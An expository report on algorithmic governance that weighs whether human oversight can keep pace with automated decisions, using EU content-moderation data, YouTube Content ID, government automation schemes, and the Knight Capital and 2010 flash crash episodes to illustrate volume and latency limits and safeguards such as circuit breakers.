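# Whether governance can run at the speed of algorithms, and what should stay with people

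## The dispute and the terms it needs

Algorithmic governance is the use of computer procedures to make, apply or enforce the rules that people live under. Tax offices use software to choose which returns to examine, social media companies use it to remove posts, and employers use it to rate staff. The procedure may be a fixed formula or a system that learned its behaviour from data. The dispute is about whether people can still supervise software that makes many decisions very quickly and, if they cannot, which parts of governing they should keep for themselves.

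Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), addressed both parts of the problem in a single argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article in the journal *Science*. He conceded that people may well be able to understand any machine they build, given enough time. But the machine can finish its task first, and then even sound criticism comes too late to prevent anything, just as a driver who sees a wall and brakes may already have hit it. A working off-switch doesn't solve the problem, because the operator may not know that it is time to use it. Similarly, a patient with ataxia can have healthy muscles and still fall over because he gets no feedback about the position of his limbs.

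Wiener therefore concluded that anyone who starts a process too fast and too irrevocable to interfere with had better be sure that it serves "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". People who think that algorithms have outrun supervision are repeating his point about speed, while those who want to fix the goals and leave the execution to machines are relying on his point about purpose. The two positions are hard to reconcile, because in Wiener's own examples somebody stated the purpose clearly and got it wrong. A bottle factory set to maximum productivity bankrupts its owner with stock he cannot sell, and a military machine trained on a war game with badly chosen rules for victory wins on points even though the country is lost. His evidence was also modest. His main working example was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20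 hours of play and training, and he offered no case from public administration. How far his argument applies to governing depends on which part of governing is meant.

### Five jobs at five speeds

This division of the work uses five governance functions: making rules, monitoring compliance, deciding cases, enforcing decisions, and revising the rules. A speed limit, for example, involves all five.

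| Governance function | The speed limit on one road | Rough pace |
|---|---|---|
| Making rules | A legislature passes a traffic act and a local authority chooses the limit | Months to years |
| Monitoring | A camera measures each passing car | A fraction of a second |
| Deciding cases | Software matches the number plate to an owner; an officer or a court hears any dispute | Seconds if nobody objects, weeks or months if somebody does |
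| Enforcing decisions | The authority sends a notice and collects the fine | Days to weeks |
| Revising rules | The authority studies accidents and complaints and changes the limit | Months to years |

These paces are order-of-magnitude estimates and vary by country. Still, a year is about three hundred million times as long as a tenth of a second, so "can governance run at algorithmic speed?" is five separate questions with no single answer. Speed cameras have long shown that monitoring can. For deciding cases, the answer depends on whether the driver objects.

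Even the work in the slow rows could speed up. In *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, his 2013 chapter for the anthology *Beyond Transparency*, the American technology publisher Tim O'Reilly imagined authorities using satellite positioning and cameras to ticket every speeding driver automatically. The speed limit could also change with traffic and weather. Rules would then be made and revised at machine speed too, and a driver would face a limit that no person had chosen for that minute. People would still set the goal, which for O'Reilly is safe roads rather than slow cars.

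Contestation, meaning the practical ability of those affected to challenge a decision and have it corrected, does not speed up in his example when tickets go out faster. A driver with a navigation log can dispute a reading without seeing the code, though the driver now has to produce the log. *Algorithmic Regulation, “Code is Law,” and the Case of Ferguson* (2014), a post on the finance blog Naked Capitalism, therefore goes too far in claiming that no appeal exists when code is closed and proprietary because nobody outside can find the bug. Wiener noted that trouble arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales work together, whichever is faster. A camera that issues a fine every few seconds and a court that hears appeals after months are such a pair, and a badly calibrated camera could send out thousands of wrongful fines before the first hearing.

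### Three positions

The Spanish political philosopher Daniel Innerarity argues in *Governance of Algorithms* (2025) that AI should be a tool for reaching goals that a public has set democratically. He thinks algorithms can optimise an objective (a stated goal, with its limits, that an algorithm is to pursue or enforce) but contribute little to choosing one. His example is the system that assigns pupils to New York City's schools. It can satisfy as many families' preferences as possible, or it can aim for a balanced social mix in each school. There are good reasons for both, and calculation cannot settle how much of one to trade for the other. That takes deliberation, the exchange of reasons among people before a collective decision. The deliberation has to include the people affected, and the public must be able to reopen the choice later. Innerarity accepts that governing is already largely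 algorithmic, and his argument is about who may decide the goals that algorithms serve.

A second camp starts from what algorithms already do. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, write that algorithmic systems now govern public life by curating the information citizens see, determining eligibility for services and standing between citizens and the state. They treat the legitimacy of this as a separate and largely unanswered question. Henry Farrell and Marion Fourcade, in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023), explain how such governing works: algorithms sort people into categories, as a bureaucracy does, and hand out opportunities by continual adjustment, as a market does. But people often cannot see the category they have been put in. When American lenders refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, people could find the boundary on a map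 and organise against it. A credit score is individual and abstract, and applicants have almost nothing to argue about when a lender bases it partly on their phone's average battery level. Somebody still sets the objective in these systems, and on the big platforms it is the company.

The strength of the claim that "algorithms already govern" depends on what "govern" means. Katzenbach and Ulbricht (2019), in *Algorithmic governance*, define governance as coordination between actors based on rules, including coordination that nobody intended. By that definition, ranking posts in a social media feed is governance, and the claim is almost trivially true. If governance covers only binding decisions made in a public's name, anyone making the claim has to show it separately for each function and office.

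O'Reilly proposes that legislators state goals, rights and limits, that regulators revise the detailed rules as programmers revise code, and that software regulate activities that are themselves software, such as electronic trading. In this report, a supervising algorithm is software that checks, limits or stops the actions of other software. The idea has returned with AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions without approval of each step. *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents might remake ten layers of public administration, and is offered as a starting point for experiment. ComplexDiscovery reported that Luukas Ilves, formerly Estonia's chief information officer, and Manuel Kilian, who directs a government technology centre in Berlin, presented a further version in Tallinn in October 2025 that covered twelve functions of government.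 *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a "governance control plane", an architecture that decides what agents may do, enforces the decision and keeps the record. Human institutions operate it. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) expect agents working at great speed and scale to widen every existing fault line in democracies, though they also look for ways in which agents could relieve the pressure.

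These camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Innerarity and Engin's group agree on the extent of automation, and O'Reilly wants goals written into law, which in a democracy means that elected people write them. The camps disagree about whether an objective stated in advance can settle the cases that later come up under it, or whether somebody must exercise judgement. Judgement here means deciding what a principle requires in a case its writers did not foresee. They also disagree about whether software may take over supervision once people cannot keep up. Engin and colleagues say that for the gravest decisions it may not, however well the software performs.

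### Where supervision runs out

"Cannot keep up" can mean two different things, and they call for different remedies.

The volume limit is the point at which there are more decisions than people can review. Suppose an agency makes *N* decisions a day, a proper review takes *m* minutes, and *k* reviewers each have *h* minutes a day. The agency has passed the limit when *N* × *m* is greater than *k* × *h*. In a hypothetical case, a million decisions a day at three minutes each would take 50,000 hours to review, which would occupy more than 8,000 people for six hours a day. The agency can hire more reviewers, review a sample, or keep its reviewers for disputed cases. Each of these helps, though a sample will miss most individual errors.

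The latency limit is the point at which the harm is done before a person could notice, decide and act. Written out, a process has passed it when

*t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) > *t*(harm).

Hiring more people does not help here, because a single decision can breach this limit. The remedies are to slow the process down, delay its effects, make them reversible, or let software act first. The inequality also applies to slower processes. Wiener's factory owner has months to act but still goes bankrupt, because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. His problem lies entirely in the first term. Legislatures can have the same problem, since a parliament that looks at an automated system once a session, as Engin and colleagues put it, is reviewing a historical record.

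Which limit applies depends on a person's role in relation to the system. A person *in* the loop approves each decision before it takes effect, like an officer who signs every speeding ticket. A person *on* the loop watches the system work and can intervene, like a technician who can shut off a faulty camera. A person *over* the loop sets the objectives and reviews overall results, like a council that aims for fewer road deaths and reads the yearly figures. The same scheme can have all three, for different functions.

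High volume is the main threat to the officer's control. Latency matters less because each ticket waits for a signature, although in some settings the wait itself does harm. Latency is a problem for the technician, because watching is useless if the damage is complete before anyone can reach the switch. The council avoids both limits because it never handles individual tickets. But it can steer only by the objective and the yearly figures, so Wiener's condition applies to it in full, and if the objective is wrong, nobody downstream is in a position to notice.

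Job titles are poor evidence of the role someone actually has. Katzenbach and Ulbricht find the usual division between humans in the loop and humans out of it too crude for the way people and machines work together, and point out that organisations and social norms also constrain what a person can do. An officer with an approval button and a quota of tickets to clear by noon is in the loop on paper. Engin and colleagues call such oversight nominal when the reviewer lacks the capacity or authority to contest the output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it, can make oversight nominal even without a quota. It also helps to ask at which step the person is involved. Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and an arrangement that its owner describes as "human decision-making" may turn out to be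 a person clicking through recommendations.

### What justifies the power

Legitimacy is the basis on which someone can justify the use of power to the people subject to it. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, argued that power can be legitimate because people consented to it or chose those who hold it (its inputs), and because it solves their problems (its results). Vivien Schmidt, another EU scholar, added a third source, the procedure in between, which depends on whether officials act openly and accountably and give those affected a hearing.

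A speed camera may have all of these or only some: residents elected the council that installed it (inputs); the operator calibrates it, the notice gives reasons and the driver can appeal (procedure); and fewer people die on the road (results). A camera that halves deaths and occasionally fines the wrong person does well on results, but that doesn't justify the fine to the person wrongly fined.

The positions base legitimacy on different sources. O'Reilly's model is the central bank. He thinks most people accept the US Federal Reserve's regulation of the money supply because the desired outcomes are clear, and the bank measures them publicly and adjusts when it misses them. His argument rests mainly on results, but also partly on open procedure. Innerarity bases legitimacy on inputs. Citizens' decisions are binding because citizens made them, however well or badly they chose, and he warns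 that the promise of optimal results tempts people to forget about procedure. Engin and colleagues look for an authorisation chain, the links that connect a decision to the people in whose name it is made. In a ministry, the chain runs from civil servant to minister to parliament to electorate.

Speed mostly affects results. A faster system may catch more fraud or prevent more crashes, but speed does not secure people's consent or give them a way to appeal. The more cautious writers, such as Engin and colleagues, admit that a government also fails the public when it declines to use a capable system that would clearly improve people's lives.

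### The questions in order

Someone judging a real arrangement, such as a benefits office's plan to have agents handle claims, can take the questions in this order.

1. Which of the five governance functions does software already perform, and does it predict, recommend, decide or execute?
2. Could people act in time? If neither the volume limit nor the latency limit applies, speed is no reason to remove them, and the office needs some other argument.
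3. Who sets the objective, and did the people subject to it have any part in the choice?
4. Does the objective settle the cases that come up, or does it leave a remainder that needs judgement?
5. If other algorithms do the supervising, who checks those, and what can they miss?
6. Where a person reviews decisions, does that person have the time, the information and the authority to overturn one?
7. Given all these answers, what would make the arrangement legitimate to a claimant whom it turns down?

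## Finding out what algorithms already decide without people

Nobody counts all the acts of governing in a society, so anyone testing whether algorithms already govern has to look where records exist. The best records come from online platforms, because a European law requires the companies to file them. Governments publish far less about their own decisions, and much of what they publish is announcements.

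### Moderation decisions in the European Union

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires a company to tell users why it has removed, hidden or demoted something they posted. The company must also send a copy of this "statement of reasons", without personal details, to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. In early September 2026, the database contained 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 platforms for the previous 180 days. The platforms marked 43% of the decisions, about 1.6 billion, as fully automated, meaning that no person made them.

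Most of these statements probably concern shopping, so their total is a poor measure of how far machines police speech. Maynard, in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, a post on a personal blog, finds that Google Shopping files the large majority of them, almost all about product listings that fall outside what the marketplace accepts. The post should be read with some caution, since it puts filings at a couple of billion a month, roughly three times what the Commission's current total implies. But the Commission's own ranking of grounds supports this finding. The most common ground is a catch-all for breaches of a company's terms, followed by unsafe or prohibited products and then missing consumer information. Social media accounts for a much smaller share. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*,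 counted 630 million statements from the eight largest social platforms in the second half of 2025.

The 43% is also an unreliable measurement. The database has separate fields for whether software found an item and whether it made the decision, as Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Transparency Falls Short*. A test of the claim needs that distinction, but the companies fill in the fields very differently. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok marks 91% of its statements as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram mark none, even though both report extensive automated moderation in their periodic transparency reports. Together they file more than a third of the eight platforms' statements. X marks practically all of its decisions as involving no automation and dates them to the day the post appeared, a combination the researchers consider implausible.

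Most of these errors seem to understate automation rather than exaggerate it. Pinterest, YouTube and LinkedIn all disclose much more automation in their periodic reports than in the database. The database also undercounts actions. The eight platforms' periodic reports list about 794 million actions that the companies took on their own initiative under their own terms, while the database lists about 625 million. For user content on YouTube, the periodic report lists 30 million and the database 170,000. The 43% figure for social media is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, though each company still uses its own definition of "fully".

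Pinterest reports that people detected nearly all of the offending items and that software then partly made the decision, which reverses the usual order. One explanation is a practice Pinterest has described elsewhere, in which a moderator judges one image and software then removes every copy of it. The timing would fit, because half of Pinterest's decisions concern items that had been online for more than a year. If this is what happens, the decisions can't be classed simply as human or automated, because a person judged one image and software then removed thousands of users' posts that nobody had looked at.

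Automated monitoring can also be widespread without being thorough. Platforms now have to report recall, the share of rule-breaking content that their systems catch. Facebook reports recall of 52% and accuracy of 100%. The accuracy figure is less impressive than it sounds, because when violations are rare, a system that flagged nothing would also be right nearly every time. YouTube reports recall of 0.15% for user content, which seems more likely to reflect a strange counting method than a system that misses almost everything. All of these figures come from the companies themselves.

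### Copyright claims on YouTube

It's much clearer who does what in Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copyrighted material. A rightsholder, such as a record label, supplies a reference copy of a work and chooses in advance whether YouTube should block any matching video, run advertisements on it and pay the rightsholder, or only track its audience. Software then compares uploads with the reference copies, decides which ones match and enforces the chosen policy in one pass. According to Google's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, over 99% of claims in the second half of 2023 came from automated detection.

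TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives a total of 2,502,941,368 claims, 14% more than the year before. Only 4,454 rightsholders made these claims, an average of about 560,000 each, and uploaders disputed 0.51% of them. In more than 90% of cases the rightsholder had chosen to take the advertising money, so enforcement here mostly redirects income rather than silencing uploaders.

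People still wrote the rules that Content ID applies. Rightsholders choose their own policies, but YouTube also has rules, some of which override those choices. For example, according to Google's *Learn about Content ID claims*, YouTube blocks any Short (its format for brief vertical videos) of one to three minutes with an active claim, whatever policy the rightsholder picked. To make a claim, the software establishes only that two recordings match. Unless the uploader objects, nobody considers the legal question of whether they had a licence or were lawfully quoting a song in order to criticise it.

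Automation creates some of the volume that makes it look unavoidable. Fifteen years ago, Google Search received about 250,000 copyright removal requests in a year. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that it processed more than five billion in 2025, mostly because rightsholders' agents, above all a firm called Link-Busters, now file them automatically. Many of the requests named addresses that Google had never indexed. No staff could read them all, but a rule that made filing slower or more expensive would reduce their number.

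### How many reviewers it would take

The earlier example of the volume limit assumed three minutes of review for each of a million decisions a day. Even at 30 seconds each, only enough for a glance, the work would take about 8,300 hours every day, or about 1,040 eight-hour shifts.

Real figures go well beyond that.

| Source of decisions | Decisions a day | Hours at 30 seconds each | Eight-hour shifts a day |
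|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical case | 1 million | 8,300 | 1,040 |
| TikTok's statements in the EU, second half of 2025 | 920,000 | 7,700 | 960 |
| Content ID claims worldwide, 2025 | 6.9 million | 57,000 | 7,100 |
| EU database, decisions marked fully automated | 9.1 million | 76,000 | 9,500 |
| EU database, all decisions | 21.1 million | 176,000 | 22,000 |

An employee works perhaps 220 days a year, so covering 22,000 shifts every day would take about 36,500 people. At three minutes per decision, the work would take six times as many.

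But people may still be able to review the decisions. The 22,000 shifts are spread over 367 platforms, some owned by the world's richest companies. TikTok would need about 1,600 employees to spend 30 seconds on each of its recorded decisions. YouTube, which filed about 280,000 statements a day in late 2025, would need about 290 shifts, and Trujillo and colleagues note that it reported 6,024 moderators whose work doesn't depend on language. Those moderators have other work, and YouTube's statements leave out many of its actions. Even so, a company that says nobody could look at every removal usually means that doing so would cost too much, and a regulator could reasonably ask for an estimate of that cost.

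Monitoring is another matter. A statement of reasons exists only where a platform restricted something. The posts that software scanned and left alone never enter the database, and they must outnumber the rest many times over. With Content ID, a person doing the software's job would have to compare each upload with every reference file and not merely confirm a match that the software has already found. For monitoring, then, the volume limit really does rule people out, while for decisions against a particular user it is often a question of budget. (Stock exchanges, where algorithms trade with one another, raise a problem of time that no number of reviewers would solve.)

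### What states have handed over

Nothing comparable exists for public administration. The Dutch and British governments keep registers of the algorithms they use, but the registers list systems rather than decisions, so the evidence on what algorithms decide without people comes mostly from laws and individual schemes.

Several of them divide the work in the same way, with software granting the easy cases and officials handling the doubtful ones. Since 2017 the German tax code has allowed tax offices to issue assessments without an official taking part. Risk software picks out returns for officials to examine. Officials must also examine a random sample, and they read any return in which the taxpayer has written an explanation in the field provided for it. The EU's 2018 regulation on ETIAS, a travel permit for visitors who need no visa, sets up a similar system. Software checks each application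 against databases and risk indicators and issues the permit if it finds nothing. It passes any hit to officials, and only they can refuse a permit. In Estonia, once parents have registered a birth, software works out which family benefits they are due, and the parents accept an offer instead of applying.

These schemes mostly use software to approve things, whereas platforms mostly use it to take things away. Automatic approvals can still do harm, for instance to the treasury, but they rarely leave anyone with a grievance. There are serious exceptions, such as Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ended in 2019. It used automated averaging of people's incomes to claim welfare debts that many of them did not owe. Which decisions a state has automated therefore matters more than how many, particularly whether software can refuse applications, impose fines or reclaim money on its own.

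These examples run on fixed rules and are older than the current wave of AI agents. The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan to bring agents into government. In April 2026, The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* reported that agents would deliver half of the country's government services within two years. Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* quotes the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, as declaring that AI is "no longer a tool", which contradicts Innerarity's position almost word for word.

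The official descriptions have since become more modest. In May, the Dubai Protocol Department's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026) described models "capable of executing tasks and making decisions independently". By November, when the cabinet approved a full strategy, the target was a transition to models "supported by" agentic AI across half of government operations, services and procedures, according to the state news agency WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge Agent 'Mira'* (2026). That wording could include software that drafts a letter for an official. The announcements also don't specify whether the half refers to types of service, individual transactions or steps within a transaction, which would give very different results. The same strategy promises to improve the quality and accuracy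 of government output by 90%, but gives no baseline. At that meeting the cabinet also reviewed the plan for Mira, an assistant meant to cover all federal services, which opens to the public only in March 2027.

What already runs is fairly routine. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), published in October, gives these examples:

- Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform renews certain licences and medical appointments before they expire, without a request from the user.
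- The emirate of Ajman completed its first renewal of a trade licence by an agent in July.
- Dubai's electricity and water authority says that it turned 16 of its 21 services into "autonomous" ones in under 90 days. Thirteen of these rely on a system for reconciling payments.

TAMM also "processes 95% of requests using AI", but the account doesn't specify whether the AI predicts, recommends, decides or executes, so the figure could cover anything from reading a form to granting a permit. The account also doesn't include the number of refusals, errors or cases that an official reopened. Human oversight reportedly remains "where required", but it is unclear who decides where that is. The plan is good evidence of what a government intends, but so far it provides little evidence of how many contested decisions agents take, and the number may be very small.

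### Who writes the rules

For three of the five functions, the records support the claim that algorithms govern. On large platforms, software does most of the monitoring and decides a great many individual cases. It usually enforces those decisions immediately, since removing a post is both the decision and the penalty. The evidence from public administration is more limited, but it supports the same conclusion for simple cases.

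It is fairly safe to infer, however, that people still write and revise most of the world's rules, although nobody appears to have measured this. The most common ground cited in the EU database is a breach of terms and conditions, which company staff write and publish. Germany's parliament passed the tax code. Even in the Emirates, the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* records that the president directed the change and that each minister heads the team carrying it out.

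Software does help with the drafting there. Sheikh Mohammed says that AI now helps to design policies, and in September 2026 he gave the cabinet an AI adviser (Al Amir, 2026, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*). Abu Dhabi's Executive Council has begun to use software that analyses proposals and summarises them before meetings. This influence isn't trivial, because what is left out of a summary can affect a decision, but the ministers can read the proposal itself and still have to vote.

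A more serious objection is that software can make rules without drafting any text. Farrell and Fourcade call this kind of ordering "high-tech modernism", adapting the political scientist James Scott's term "high modernism". Scott used it for twentieth-century planners' confidence that they could redesign society once they had sorted it into standard categories, with tools such as land registers and permanent surnames. Those categories were crude, but somebody had written them down. A learning system derives its categories from data about what people do, and the categories shift as people respond to them. If a rule is whatever determines how the authorities treat you, such a system makes rules that no official could show you in writing.

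Content moderation shows how this happens. A company writes a policy against harassment, staff label some thousands of posts as harassment or not, and a model learns to predict the labels. It gives every new post *x* a score *s*(*x*) between 0 and 1, and the platform removes the post when

*s*(*x*) ≥ *τ*,

where *τ* is a threshold that somebody picked. The rule in force is the set of posts that score above *τ*, and the written policy is only one of the things that shaped it. Suppose a platform receives 100 million posts a day and 0.2% of them score between 0.8 and 0.9. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 removes 200,000 more posts a day although not a word of the policy has changed. Retraining the model on new data moves the boundary again, and this time nobody need have chosen a new threshold.

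A gap between the written rule and the applied one isn't enough to show that algorithms legislate, because human enforcement has always had such gaps. If the police ignore drivers who are slightly over the limit, the real speed limit is higher than the one on the sign, and no parliament voted for the difference. But algorithmic enforcement differs in two ways that matter. A police chief can say what the tolerance is, whereas an engineer often can't say in general terms what separates the posts just above a model's threshold from those just below it. Police officers also vary in how they apply a rule, while a new version of a model changes the treatment of every user at once.

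In *Algorithmic Regulation: A Critical Interrogation* (2018), the legal scholar Karen Yeung sorts these systems by three features. The standard of behaviour is either fixed or adapted by the system. The system either reacts to what people have done or predicts what they will do. It either acts by itself or recommends something to a person. Together, these options give eight possible types. Some familiar cases fit roughly as follows.

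| Case | Standard | Monitoring | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content ID | Fixed | Reacts | Automatic |
| Speed camera with automatic fines | Fixed | Reacts | Automatic |
| Software that picks tax returns for an official to examine | Fixed by tax law | Predicts | Recommends |
| O'Reilly's speed limit that changes with traffic | Adaptive | Reacts | Automatic |
| Ranking of a social media feed | Adaptive | Predicts | Automatic |

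The objection is strong only where the standard is adaptive. YouTube's 2.5 billion claims a year are evidence that software enforces rules on an immense scale, but not that it makes them. The feed best supports Farrell and Fourcade, because its standard for which posts to show changes with every click. Even there, the adaptation serves a goal, such as time spent on the site, that people at the company chose and could replace. Yeung's adaptive standards likewise adjust conduct to a goal fixed in advance.

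Public figures from the EU database cover demotion as a penalty but not ordinary ranking, which probably affects what people see far more than removals do. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a 2025 article in the journal Internet Policy Review, describes how platforms upload their statements automatically and calls the result a system of "automated transparency". A statement gives the ground for a decision, but it doesn't show whether last month's version of the model would have decided differently.

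Someone judging a particular system can learn more by asking who last changed the rule, when, and which cases were decided differently as a result. Somebody should be able to answer these questions for Content ID or a tax assessment. If the model was retrained and nobody knows which decisions changed, then software is making some of the rules, even if a committee approved the policy.

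## Working out whether people could act in time

An organisation can estimate whether a process will pass the latency limit before it switches the process on. It needs a rate of harm and three lengths of time:

*L* = *r* × (*t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act)).

*L* is the loss before anyone intervenes, and *r* is the harm per minute, measured in money, wrongful refusals or whatever else is at stake. People can't act in time if *L* is larger than *D*, the largest loss that the organisation can tolerate or undo afterwards. Dividing *D* by *r* gives the minutes available, which is *t*(harm) in the earlier inequality, so the two tests are equivalent, but this one includes the size of the loss.

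The formula assumes a constant rate of harm. If the rate changes, the loss is the sum of the harm in each minute until somebody stops the process, and a botched attempt to stop it can increase the rate. Both the arithmetic and this complication apply to a stock market accident in 2012.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its order router, the software that splits up customers' orders and sends them to exchanges, sent millions of orders that no customer had placed. Knight lost over $460 million on positions it built up in about 45 minutes, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order that the firm accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

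The trouble began when a technician missed one of the router's eight servers while copying new code to them. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned it on. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. So when the market opened, the eighth server kept trading on orders it had already filled, and 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

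Spread evenly over 45 minutes, Knight's loss comes to about $10.2 million a minute. Ten months earlier, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks accidentally used test data in live trading, and it had carried on with a few narrow corrections. If $7.5 million was the most Knight could tolerate losing, its staff had about 44 seconds to notice the fault, decide what to do and do it.

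Knight's own limit was much tighter, at $2 million for the account where the unwanted positions accumulated. By the end, Knight was $3.5 billion long in some stocks and $3.15 billion short in others. If the positions grew at an even pace, they grew by nearly $2.5 million a second, and the account passed its limit within the first second. That is too fast for anyone watching a screen to enforce the limit. Software could have enforced it, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that stopped orders. Its monitoring program gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

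Human reaction time explains the first minute of Knight's 45-minute loss much better than it explains the rest. Senior staff quickly noticed the account growing when the market opened, but deciding what to do took far longer because the account held positions from several sources and nobody could tell where the new ones came from. The technology team searched for the fault while the router was still running. At one point it removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and they started to run Power Peg as well. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff can disconnect a system without knowing what is wrong with it, so a rule to do so whenever the account passed its limit and nobody could explain why would have saved most of the time spent deciding.

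People also had a chance to act before there was any harm. An internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that referred to an error called "Power Peg disabled", starting at about 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. If a second technician had checked the installation, staff wouldn't have needed that time at all. The Knight case is therefore weaker evidence that people are too slow than it seems from the 44-second figure alone.

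A legal duty to install automatic limits is little use if nobody tests whether the limits exist. An SEC rule already in force required brokers to have controls that block mistaken orders and orders above preset financial limits, and it required the chief executive to certify each year that the controls complied. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

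### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Knight's software was broken, but two years earlier, many firms' programs had worked more or less as their owners intended and together brought down prices across the American markets in a few minutes. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

Much of the action took place in the E-mini, a contract traded electronically in Chicago whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a detailed summary in the trade press, gives this sequence, in New York time:

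- By 2:30 p.m. share prices were already down about 2.5% on worries about European government debt. Standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion.
- At 2:32 a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in its shares. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
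- High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within moments, absorbed some of the first sales. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, and the price fell about 3%.
- In the seconds after 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, and ended up with only about 200 more than before. The price dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds, and standing offers to buy dwindled to $58 million.
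- At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. The fund's algorithm kept selling into the rising market until 2:51.

The fund company had made a sale of this size before. For that sale, it combined manual trading with algorithms that accounted for price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, according to the passage Donald Marron quotes in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010). This time the whole sale took 20 minutes. The algorithm sped up whenever volume rose, and its own sales helped raise the volume.

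A simplified model shows how strong that feedback could be. Suppose that unrelated trading amounts to *B* contracts a minute and that each contract the fund sells changes hands *m* times within the minute. Total volume in minute *t* is then

*V*(*t*) = *B* + 0.09 × *m* × *V*(*t* − 1).

Volume settles at about 1.1 times *B* if each contract changes hands once, and at about 1.8 times *B* if each changes hands five times. If each changes hands more than about 11 times, volume never settles, and the algorithm sells faster every minute until it runs out of contracts. Real trading was messier, but the model shows why rapid reselling among a few firms was dangerous when a large seller set its pace by volume alone.

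Under the latency formula, people would have had very little time to act. If the price had kept falling at 1.7% every 15 seconds, a supervisor who needed one minute in total would have stepped in after a further fall of nearly 7%. The exchange's pause started without a supervisor. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that it began when a cascade of automatic sell orders was about to push the price more than 6 index points, a range fixed in advance. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it does at the start of each day.

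The timing makes it plausible that the pause ended the fall, and a 2014 version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues recommends more such pauses. But this was a single event, and buyers might have returned a few seconds later anyway. What triggered the fall is also disputed. In FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the seller objects that the E-mini rose during its trade. The E-mini did rise in the minutes after the pause, while the algorithm was still selling, but that doesn't rule out that the algorithm's earlier selling triggered the fall.

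The pause did not protect individual shares, which fared worse after 2:45. Sharp price moves set off automatic shutdowns at many trading firms. Each firm had good reasons to stop, such as the possibility that its price data were wrong. But when many stopped at once, almost nobody was left to buy, and some shares traded for a penny while others went for $100,000. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from where the shares had started, and exchanges later cancelled those trades. A halt that is sensible for one firm can therefore make matters worse for everyone else, unless somebody coordinates when trading stops and how it restarts.

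People did the rest of the work, which took weeks or months. The CFTC needed a few weeks to assemble the futures data, as an official recalled in an SEC speech, and the full report took almost five months. The first new safeguard for individual shares started on 10 June, five weeks after the crash.

### Halts, limits and kill switches

That first safeguard was a circuit breaker. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, all US exchanges had to stop trading it for five minutes, according to CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Price bands replaced this system from 2013 because the breaker took effect only after a bad trade had happened.

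| Safeguard | What triggers it | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in E-mini trading, as in 2010 | Automatic orders about to push the price beyond a set range | Stops trades for five seconds and reopens with an auction |
| Circuit breaker for one share, from 2010 | A 10% move within five minutes | Stops trading in the share for five minutes |
| Price bands, from 2013 | An order priced too far from the recent average | Prevents the trade, and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds |
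| Pre-trade limits at a broker | A mistaken or duplicate order, or one that breaches a financial limit | Refuses the order |
| Kill switch | A command from staff, or a breached limit | Cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones |

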